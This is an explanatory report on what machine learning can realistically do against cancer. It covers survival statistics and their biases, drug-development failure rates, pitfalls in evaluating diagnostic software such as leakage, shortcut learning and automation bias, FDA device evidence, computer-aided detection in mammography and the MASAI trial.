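# Machine learning against cancer: what it can deliver soon, and what overstated promises do to public trust in AI

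## What would count as a large gain against cancer

Cancer is a family of diseases in which some of the body's cells grow and divide when they should not, and can invade other tissue. Nearly 21 million people were diagnosed with cancer in 2024 and 9.8 million died of it, according to American Cancer Society figures reported by the health magazine POZ (2026). Machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, is the main method of today's artificial intelligence (AI). Cancer researchers use it to read scans, choose treatments and design drugs. Heads of AI companies have said AI could end most cancer within about ten years, but many oncologists and drug makers say this cannot happen so fast.

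Judging that dispute requires settling what counts as progress. A more accurate scan or a faster laboratory is a real result, but neither is the same as what doctors call clinical benefit, which means that patients live longer or better.

### More than 100 diseases

There are more than 100 types of cancer, according to *What Is Cancer?*, a guide from the US government's National Cancer Institute. Most are named after the organ or type of cell in which they begin. Even two patients with lung cancer can carry different faulty genes and need different drugs.

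All these diseases involve damage to genes that control growth. The National Cancer Institute explains that proto-oncogenes normally help cells grow, and that an altered or overactive one can keep a cell alive and growing when it should stop. Tumour suppressor genes restrain growth, and a cell that loses them may divide without control. Other genes repair damaged DNA. When those fail, mutations build up in other genes, and pieces of chromosomes are lost or duplicated.

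Because the mutations continue, a tumour usually contains many related but different lineages of cells by the time a doctor finds it, and a growth that has spread to the liver may differ from the original in the lung. Suppose a drug kills 99.9% of the cells in a tumour of a billion. A million survive, and if some of them survive because a mutation protects them, their descendants inherit the protection. Scans show the tumour shrinking for some months and then growing back, and the drug no longer works against it. Doctors can combine drugs or switch to another, but these treatments also select for resistant cells.

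*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) lists this variety, between and within tumours, among the reasons cancer drugs take so long to develop, cost so much and fail so often. Broad advances are still possible, because some mutations recur in many types of cancer, and a drug aimed at one of them can help patients whose tumours began in different organs. But a single cure for "cancer" would have to work on diseases with different faults and keep working as each tumour changed.

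### Cure, remission, survival and mortality

Remission means that the signs of a cancer have diminished (partial remission) or that tests no longer find any (complete remission). Cure means that the cancer is gone and will never return. No test can confirm a cure when treatment ends, because a handful of remaining cells, too few for any scan to show, can restart the disease, so doctors infer a cure from years without a relapse.

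Survival is a statistic about people diagnosed with cancer, usually the share still alive five years later. American registries report relative survival, which divides that share by the share expected to be alive among similar people in the general population, to remove the effect of deaths from other causes. *Cancer statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's yearly count (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026), reports relative survival of 70% for diagnoses from 2015 to 2021, up from 63% in the mid-1990s. Mortality is the number of cancer deaths in the whole population. In the United States, it was 141 per 100,000 people in 2023, after adjustment for age.

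Survival is measured from diagnosis, so it can rise even when no one lives longer. Imagine a woman who will die of her cancer at 70 whatever her doctors do. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67, she survives three years. If a screening test, offered to people without symptoms, finds the same tumour at 63, she survives seven years but still dies at 70. If every patient in a town were like her, screening would raise five-year survival from zero to 100% without changing the death rate. This is called lead-time bias, and it can make national statistics misleading. The Conversation's *When talking about cancer screening, survival rates mislead* describes research on the years 1950 to 1995, when five-year survival rose for every cancer in the study. The cancers with the biggest rises in survival were not the ones with the biggest falls in deaths, and for some the death rate went up.

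Screening also finds slow-growing tumours more easily than aggressive ones, which can appear and cause symptoms between tests. Scientific American's *#NIHMiM12 the Spreading Shadow of Cancer Angst* calls this length bias. Patients whose cancers are found by screening therefore have milder disease on average, and would outlive the others even without treatment.

Overdiagnosis is the extreme case. In their paper on overdiagnosis in cancer, Welch and Black define it as the diagnosis of a condition that would otherwise never have caused symptoms or death. The tumour may grow too slowly to matter, or something else may kill the person first. The magazine Cancer Today gives the example of a man whose lung cancer is found at screening two weeks before a fatal heart attack. Overdiagnosis exposes people to surgery and drugs they did not need, and it also inflates survival rates. If 50 of 100 patients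 live five years, five-year survival is 50%. If another 100 people are diagnosed with harmless tumours and all of them live five years, survival rises to 75%, but the number of deaths is still 50.

Siegel and colleagues therefore treat mortality as the better indicator of progress. Some rises in survival do reflect progress, though. Five-year survival rose from 16% in the mid-1990s to 35% for people whose melanoma had already spread to distant organs, and from 2% to 10% for people with lung cancer at that stage. New drugs arrived over the same period, and death rates from both cancers fell.

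### From a drug target to an approved drug

Drug development starts with a target, a molecule in the body (usually a protein) that the drug should act on. Chemists look for a compound that affects the target and test it in cells and animals before trials in people begin. Phase I trials mainly test safety and dose, Phase II trials provide the first evidence of whether the drug works, and Phase III trials are large studies to confirm the effect, usually by comparing the drug with the existing treatment. The regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the results.

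Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, used data from 2000 to 2018 to estimate how long cancer drugs spend in each stage and how many get through it. Singhera and colleagues give failure rates for 2017 to 2025.

| Stage | Patients per trial | Months until the next stage begins | Failure rate, 2000–2018 (Sertkaya and colleagues) | Failure rate, 2017–2025 (Singhera and colleagues) |
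|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | – | 31 | 32% | – |
| Phase I | 58 | 19 | 39% | 65% |
| Phase II | 137 | 32 | 73% | 79% |
| Phase III | 293 | 39 | 57% | 44% |
| FDA review | – | 10 (to approval) | 15% | – |

The months add up to about 11 years, a little over eight of them after the first trial in people begins. Singhera and colleagues put the whole route at 14 years, which matches the sum of the full phase lengths. Because the phases overlap, 11 years is the better estimate of elapsed time. The 31 months of laboratory work are an average for all kinds of drugs.

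More recent figures, again for all diseases, show no clear acceleration. Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers. The figure was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, an IQVIA executive writes in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). A good part of that time goes on organisation. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, and the pauses between one trial and the next grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that cancer trials take 30% to 40% longer than others, partly because of complex designs and long courses of treatment.

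Most cancer drug candidates are never approved. Sertkaya and colleagues' figures put the approval rate at 4.1% for cancer drugs that enter laboratory and animal testing, and about 6% for those that reach Phase I. The newer failure rates imply roughly 4% from Phase I. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, a white paper from the data firm Citeline, found 4.7% for cancer between 2014 and 2023, against 6.7% for all diseases. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2019) gave an older estimate of 3.4% for cancer. These analyses cover different years and use different counting methods, so the decimals mean little, but one in twenty is a fair base rate.

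Phase II has the highest failure rate of any phase. In it, a drug has to show an effect in patients, whereas Phase I mostly tests whether they can tolerate it. The table also suggests that drugs now fail earlier, with more dropping out in Phase I and fewer in Phase III, though its two failure columns rest on different data. Chancellor saw a similar shift across all diseases and attributes it to companies looking for signs of an effect already in Phase I and abandoning weak candidates before the expensive trials. Not every failure is due to biology, since the cancer market is crowded and companies often drop a drug because it would not sell.

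Regulators approve some drugs on Phase II trials alone, commonly based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measure such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for survival. Patients get the drug years sooner, but at that point nobody knows whether it lengthens their lives. For example, a tumour may shrink but then return in resistant form, so the patient lives no longer.

### Standards of evidence

Software that reads scans or recommends treatments does not pass through Phases I to III, but one can still rank the evidence for it. The makers of a program that looks for breast cancer in mammograms, for example, will first report its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases. The score allows comparison with other programs, but it is weak evidence of how the program will perform at a hospital whose machines and patients differ from those in the set.

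A harder test uses past cases from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Singhera and colleagues warn that models can learn incidental features of the data, such as the quirks of particular instruments, as if they were signs of disease. Success on independently collected records makes that less likely. Still, the outcomes are already known, and the test hasn't changed anyone's care. In a prospective study, the program makes its prediction before anyone knows the answer. If the study takes place in a working clinic, it also shows how staff use the prediction, which they may ignore or rely on too much.

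A randomised trial assigns people by chance to the new method or the old one, so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the method. Random assignment is particularly important in screening, because people who attend tests regularly also tend to look after their health in other ways and would do better than average even without the tests.

Even a randomised trial cannot distinguish lives saved from overdiagnoses if it only counts the tumours found. *Fool's gold, lost treasures, and the randomized clinical trial* explains that cancer researchers generally regard randomised trials that measure survival as the gold standard, because death is unambiguous and randomisation is the best protection against bias. (Lead time does not distort the results of a treatment trial, because survival in both groups is measured from the time of random assignment.) The paper also criticises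 the cost of trials, which averages $47,000 per patient in Phase III, and argues that such costs slow progress because researchers can test far fewer ideas. This criticism is fair, and it is a reason to use cheaper evidence when deciding what to try next, but that evidence does not prove that patients live longer.

How much a method reduces deaths in a whole population depends heavily on access, so one that succeeds in every trial can still barely change the national figure. Trials have shown that screening for cervical, colorectal, lung and breast cancer saves lives, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers*. For lung cancer, Siegel and colleagues report that screening with low-dose CT scans cuts the odds of dying from the disease by 16% to 24% among people at high risk. In 2022, only 18% of eligible Americans had had such a scan in the past year.

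### The trend to beat

The American cancer death rate rose for most of the twentieth century, largely because smoking drove up lung cancer in men. It peaked in 1991, and by 2023 it had fallen by 34%. Siegel and colleagues estimate that 4.8 million fewer people died of cancer than would have if the rate had stayed at its peak.

The decline in cancer deaths is attributed to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, in proportions that vary by cancer. The share of Americans who smoke fell from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023, and the lung cancer death rate among men has dropped by 62% since 1990. The breast cancer death rate has fallen by 44% since 1989, and one study attributes three quarters of that decline to treatment and the rest to screening. Treatment has contributed more in recent years, with better survival at a given stage of disease accounting for nearly 174,000 fewer deaths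 across all cancers between 2010 and 2019.

Since 2001 the overall cancer death rate has fallen by 1.5% a year, which compounds to about 14% in ten years. This is a sensible baseline for judging any promise about cancer. A "large" gain means that the death rate falls clearly faster than this, and "near-term" means within about ten years. Doubling the pace to 3% a year would cut the death rate by 26% in a decade. Halving the death rate in a decade would require a fall of 6.7% a year.

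Cancer death rates sometimes fall faster than 1.5% a year. Melanoma deaths had been flat for two decades when new drugs for metastatic disease arrived. The death rate then fell by nearly 6% a year from 2013 to 2017, before the decline slowed to 1.2% a year. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* reports that lung cancer mortality among American men fell by about 4.4% a year from 2012 to 2024. Decades of declining smoking contributed to that fall. For cancer as a whole, *Global patterns and trends in cancer-related premature death* reports that South Korea had the steepest decline among the 47 countries with twenty years of data, about 3.7% a year from 2003 to 2022. That figure covers only premature deaths, so it is only loosely comparable with the American rate. None of these declines reached 6.7% a year.

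The death rate has weaknesses as a measure. The figures are slow to appear, and the American ones for 2023 came out in January 2026. The rate can also fall while the number of deaths rises. Between 2022 and 2023 it fell by 1.5%, but almost 5,000 more people died, because the population had grown and aged. It also misses benefits other than longer life, such as sparing a patient an operation that would not have helped. A faster fall would not by itself show that machine learning had caused it, since past reductions in smoking will go on lowering the death rate regardless of AI. Evidence that machine learning had contributed would have to come from trials.

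## Why a high test score may not help patients

Claims about diagnostic software usually rest on two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without cancer whom it clears. A program that reads mammograms gives each image a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. To compare programs without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random cancer case gets a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

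### What an alarm means when cancer is rare

None of these figures depends on how common the disease is, but the chance that a flagged person has it does. Suppose 1,000 people attend screening, 6 of them have cancer, and the program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It flags 90% of the 6 people with cancer, or about 5, and 10% of the 994 healthy people, or about 99. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have cancer, is 5.4 / (5.4 + 99.4), or about 5%.

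Test sets usually contain far more cancers than a screening clinic sees, because it takes a great many ordinary mammograms to collect enough cancers to measure sensitivity. In a test set of 500 cancers and 500 healthy cases, the same program raises 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, and the positive predictive value is 90%. If prevalence is the share of the people tested who have cancer, the general formula is:

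positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 6 in 1,000 people tested have cancer, perfect sensitivity would raise the share of positive results that are correct to only 5.7%, whereas a specificity of 99% would raise it to 35%. The program is much better at ruling cancer out. Someone it clears has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having cancer, down from 1 in 167 before the test.

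In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran commercial software on 22,673 past mammograms from a Swiss screening programme, which included 130 cancers. With a single threshold for all mammography machines, the software flagged 18.6% of the images and caught 109 of the cancers, so roughly one flag in 39 was correct. The radiologists had recalled 706 women and found 115 cancers, about one for every six recalls. The comparison puts the software at a disadvantage, since the radiologists worked in pairs and discussed doubtful cases, and the maker intends the software to assist radiologists, not to decide alone. Blum and colleagues also chose the threshold that maximised sensitivity and specificity together, which ignores how rare cancer is.

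### Leaks from the test into the training

The arithmetic so far applies only if the sensitivity and specificity figures are accurate. Data leakage can inflate both. Leakage occurs when a model's training or test data contain information about the answer that the model would not have in real use. In the simplest case, scans of one patient end up in both the training set and the test set, and the model recognises the patient instead of the disease.

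In a prominent 2020 study, a team reported that traces of microbial DNA in tissue and blood differed between 33 types of cancer, and that machine learning could use them to tell the cancers apart almost perfectly, which suggested a new kind of blood test. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, re-analysed the data and found that most of the supposedly bacterial sequences were human. They also found that a step in processing the raw counts had created an artificial signature, even for microbes that nobody had detected in the samples. The models could use this signature to tell the cancers apart without any real biological difference. The test samples had gone through the same processing, so testing the models on them did not expose the leak.

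The original team defended its work in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, citing confirmation in an independent group of patients. *Nature* nevertheless retracted the paper in 2024, according to *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*. By then other groups had built on it, and Gihawi and colleagues counted more than a dozen follow-up studies with the same weakness. One of them predicted patients' prognosis and response to drugs. Its authors withdrew it after they could not reproduce their results with an updated method, as Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) explain in their *Retraction Note*.

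Testing on independently collected samples makes such errors easier to catch, but it is not yet routine. *The multi-omics fallacy in microbiome science* cites a review of 102 studies that tried to classify people by their gut microbes. Only 12% of those studies reported an AUC from a truly independent test set.

### Cases that are easier than real ones

Even a test without leaks can be too easy. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested Google's mammography program on the records of 115,973 British women. The program's sensitivity was 91% for cancers that screening had found at the time, but these were cancers that radiologists had been able to see. The researchers also followed the women for 39 months and added interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, and cancers found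 at the next round. The program had flagged only a quarter of these additional cancers, and its sensitivity for all the cancers was 54%.

The first human reader scored 44% by the same count, so the program still did better than a radiologist. Some of the later cancers may have been impossible to see on the earlier image. Both figures are correct, but a press release that gave only the 91% would mislead people about how many cancers the program misses.

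Doctors can also make a test easier by choosing which cases go into it. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes a melanoma app that reached an AUC of 0.96 at 36 Swedish health centres. Clinicians had selected the lesions, which covered a restricted range, and Jain and colleagues rated the study at high risk of bias. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Tools Across the Hepato-Pancreato-Biliary Surgical Pathway* reports that some diagnostic studies in liver, pancreas and bile duct surgery used only "ideal" images or left out very challenging cases.

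### Cues from the hospital instead of the disease

Models pick up incidental features of their data because training strengthens any pattern that separates the examples. Researchers call this shortcut learning. For example, a large referral hospital might supply most of the advanced tumours in a collection and stain its slides a little darker than other hospitals do. A model that responds to dark stain will identify advanced cancer fairly well in that collection, but not at a hospital with a different stain.

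Many cancer models train on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour slides and genetic data, but its slides can reveal which hospital they came from. *Biased data, biased AI* examined 8,579 of the slides, from more than 140 institutions. Features from a neural network trained only on non-medical pictures identified the institution with 70% accuracy, and features from a network trained to classify cancers did so with over 86% accuracy. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* found that survival, mutations and other features also vary between the hospitals in the collection, so recognising the hospital can help a model predict them. Standardising the colours did not remove the differences that identify the hospital. The paper's remedy is to divide the data so that no hospital supplies slides for both training and validation.

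Models still often rely on statistical shortcuts. The oncology news site ecancer reports on a 2026 University of Warwick study of more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. The study compared models meant to infer a tumour's molecular features from microscope images, and found that much of their high accuracy came from such shortcuts. Dr Minhas, one of the researchers, said in the university's announcement that these tools should not replace molecular testing until evaluation improves.

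*Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions a model for classifying skin photographs that rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when there were pen marks next to them, which significantly lowered its specificity. This is probably because doctors draw on the skin around lesions that worry them, so the ink and the melanomas appear together in the training pictures.

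### New patients and new machines

Dataset shift means that the patients, equipment or images in use differ from those in the training or test data. After their study of past records, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's program at 12 London screening sites in 2023, without letting it influence anyone's care. They had set its threshold using data from 2016. The program flagged 11% to 12% of the women, while the first human reader flagged 4% to 5%. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as before, so it still ranked the images well, but too many scored above the old threshold. The researchers moved the threshold after about two weeks, and the share of women the program flagged fell to 6.7% at one screening service and 10% at the other.

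The make of the machine can matter as much as the year. In the Swiss data, the program's sensitivity at the common threshold was 90.5% on Siemens machines and 65.7% on Philips machines. Its developer had trained it mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, and it gave Philips images much lower scores (a median of 3 out of 100, against 10 for Siemens). Setting a separate threshold for each machine raised the Philips sensitivity to 77%, still the lowest of the three makes. Only 35 of the cancers were imaged on Philips machines, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Blum and colleagues conclude that clinics may need to stop using the program on some machines.

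A model can also do worse on a different kind of photograph. Dermatologists often examine moles through a dermoscope, a lit magnifying lens. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* reports a model that missed 8 of 106 melanomas in dermoscopic images and 38 of 106 in ordinary close-ups. Such a model might therefore miss more melanomas if people used it with a phone camera.

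### Doctors who follow wrong advice or ignore good advice

Most diagnostic software affects patients only through a doctor, and doctors can be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard the evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion* calls a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experiment on this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. With each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had chosen it. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

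The experimenters set how often the advice was wrong, so the result shows how strongly bad advice can influence judgment, not how often this happens in hospitals. The effect does not seem limited to mammography. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable.

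Doctors also reject good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. The best recent numbers come from general medicine. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a large language model in 16 Kenyan clinics. The model, a program trained on text to write answers in ordinary language, checked clinicians' notes and raised a red alert when it detected a serious problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts considered the clinicians' choice justified in just 28% of cases.

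Ignoring alarms is sometimes sensible when few of them are correct (a low positive predictive value). Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, describe a program used in more than half of American hospitals to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent test found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Staff who receive that many alerts soon stop reading them carefully.

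Software can also change how doctors read images without advising them on any particular one. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that if a program sorts mammograms by risk, the radiologist with the high-risk pile sees far more cancers than usual and may shift their threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious without noticing.

### Accuracy, decisions and outcomes

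Announcements about medical AI often merge three claims: the model is accurate, it changes what doctors do, and patients do better. Each claim needs its own evidence. An accurate model changes nothing if the doctor would have reached the same diagnosis without it. A changed decision may not help the patient, because no better treatment exists or because the extra cancers found would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis).

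*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) mentions a trial in which doctors who saw a model's predictions of which cancer patients were likely to die had more conversations with patients about serious illness. These conversations may well be worth having, but counting them doesn't show that anyone lived longer or better.

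The Kenyan trial measured both clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes. Independent experts rated notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as clearly better when clinicians had the model, and the odds of an appropriate plan were about 1.7 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of these clinicians' patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not have the model. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate pointed to fewer failures with the model. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

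In NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, offered the explanation that many common illnesses clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning changes few outcomes. Untreated cancers rarely clear up, so a better decision could matter more, but finding out whether it did would take years.

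Other trials show the same gap. Jain and colleagues found ten studies of machine-learning tools for clinicians in everyday primary care. One tool that read electrocardiograms raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. Another that searched health records for signs of dementia did not raise diagnoses when used alone. Two trials measured outcomes that matter to patients, and neither showed a benefit. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* likewise concludes that these systems change what clinicians do, but that there is much less evidence that they change what happens to patients.

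### The evidence behind authorised devices

In the United States, makers bring nearly all AI devices to market by showing equivalence to an existing product, which does not require a new clinical trial. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public documents on all 903 devices it had listed by August 2024. Radiology accounted for 77% of them. The documents reported a clinical study for 56% of the devices, stated that there was none for 24%, and were unclear about the rest. Of the 505 studies, 8% were prospective without randomisation and 2.4% were randomised. Half of the entries did not give the design, so the true shares could be higher.

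Abulibdeh and colleagues examined a newer list of 1,357 devices, running up to December 2025. They could link 34 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main outcome was something like death, serious illness or quality of life. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, which made up 78% of the list, three had a registered trial of any kind.

These counts are probably too low. The search for registered trials relied on links in the FDA's summaries, some of which were inaccessible, and it did not systematically cover unregistered studies. Windecker and colleagues had found 53 prospective or randomised studies in a shorter list. Abulibdeh and colleagues also did not compare these devices with devices without AI, which may have equally little evidence behind them. Still, the true counts would have to be many times higher for evidence of patient benefit to be common.

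Recalls, in which a maker corrects or withdraws a product, give some idea of what happens after a device is cleared. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, 182 times in total. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the usual share for devices cleared by the same route. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation.

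The link between lacking a clinical study and being recalled may be weaker than it looks. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, re-examined the 903 devices and found that makers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But makers had also recalled 12% of products that combine software with physical equipment, against 2% of those that are software alone. After the researchers adjusted for such features, the estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely. The most common problem among the recalled devices was how people used them, which a test on stored images would not have uncovered.

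### What randomised trials have found, and which tools need them

Most randomised trials of AI in healthcare report favourable results. Han and colleagues reviewed 86 trials published up to late 2023 and found a favourable main result in 81%. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, used different criteria and searched up to January 2026. Of the 54 trials they included, 40 were positive, nine neutral, four mixed and one negative.

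A success rate near 80% is weaker evidence of benefit to patients than it seems. In 54% of the trials that Han and colleagues reviewed, the main outcome was diagnostic yield or performance, such as how many growths a doctor found during a colonoscopy. Most of the trials took place at a single centre, the median number of patients was 359, and trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Ceccarelli and colleagues count diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome, so a trial in their review can count as "positive" without having improved anyone's health.

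Cardiology is further along. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* covers 31 randomised trials with nearly 1.7 million patients, showing that very large trials of medical AI are feasible. EMJ's *AI Boosts Cardiovascular Care Outcomes* describes another review that found signs of measurable clinical benefit, although in many of the trials people knew who had the AI's help.

Not everyone accepts that each tool needs such a trial. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a randomised trial was unnecessary for INTERNIST-1, an early program that suggested possible diagnoses to physicians and replaced a search of the medical literature. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, calls for validation in proportion to risk and accepts data from routine care for lower-risk systems. Trials can also be impractical. Makers may have replaced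 a program by the time its trial ends, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as death. For software that reads images, Han and colleagues suggest that a paired study may be better than a randomised trial for testing accuracy, because it compares readings with and without AI on the same patients.

These are good reasons not to demand a trial of a program that measures a tumour the radiologist has already found, but they carry less weight for software that selects which scans a doctor looks at. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* itself calls randomised trials essential for triage tools, since an error at that stage can keep a patient from getting care. Much of the software for cancer screening is used for triage. A paired study can show that it finds more tumours,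 but not whether it lengthens anyone's life, because both readings belong to the same patient, who receives only one course of care.

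## Finding cancer earlier with scans, scopes and blood tests

Software has helped to read mammograms in American clinics since 1998, when the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious areas on an image for a radiologist to check. The agency based its approval on promising results from test sets. In 2001 radiologists still used CAD for less than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients, and it later cost the country more than $400 million a year, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

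### Early mammography software in ordinary clinics

Seven of 43 mammography facilities studied in three states installed computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002, when it was first spreading. Their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means more false alarms, and their biopsy rate rose by a fifth. Yet radiologists found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with CAD, hardly more than the 4.15 they found without it. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to rule out chance.

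The mix of cancers found did change, with ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, rising from 28% to 37% of the total. The programs tended to mark calcifications, specks of calcium that often accompany DCIS. Many cases of DCIS never become dangerous, so finding more of them may save few lives.

CAD's many false marks help to explain the poor results. For every mark it put on a real cancer, it put nearly 2,000 on harmless tissue. Radiologists would have recalled almost everyone if they had acted on every mark, so they had to dismiss nearly all of them and could easily have dismissed a correct one too.

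These clinics were new to CAD and still used film, so their results might not apply to digital mammograms read by radiologists experienced with CAD. Lehman and colleagues therefore examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, and used cancer registries to identify which women had cancer. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, while specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

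Among the 107 radiologists who sometimes used CAD and sometimes did not, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Radiologists may be more likely to pass over a visible tumour if the software has not marked it, though Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this result comes from a subgroup.

All these comparisons are observational, and clinics that bought CAD may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised trial of 31,057 women in England, with results more favourable to CAD. Most of the mammograms were read both by one radiologist with CAD and by two radiologists without it. The single reader caught 87.2% of the cancers that either method found, compared with 87.7% for the pair, but recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%).

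CAD could therefore stand in for a second radiologist, at least in a trial. But American clinics usually had only one radiologist read each mammogram, and adding CAD to that single reading brought no measurable benefit. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on the work of Lehman and colleagues, Fenton argued that society should not invest broadly in a medical technology until large studies show that it works in practice and is worth the cost.

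Today's programs are mostly convolutional neural networks, which learn what cancer looks like from large collections of mammograms. Early CAD relied much more on features that engineers specified by hand. The newer programs also give the whole examination a score for how likely it is to show cancer. A clinic can use that score to decide how many radiologists should read the examination, which it could not do with the marks from early CAD.

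### The MASAI trial

In Sweden, as in many European countries, two radiologists read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with a program called Transpara, which scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The program also gave the radiologists decision support while they read.

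Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table also includes group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

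| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found the extra cancers without raising many more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it. The reading workload fell by 44%, about what one would expect if nine in ten examinations needed one reader instead of two.

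The saving in work is the most certain result, and it may also be the most useful for a country short of radiologists. The effect on patients is harder to judge and depends largely on the interval cancers, which tend to be more dangerous than the tumours that screening finds. A program that only found additional harmless tumours would not change the number of interval cancers.

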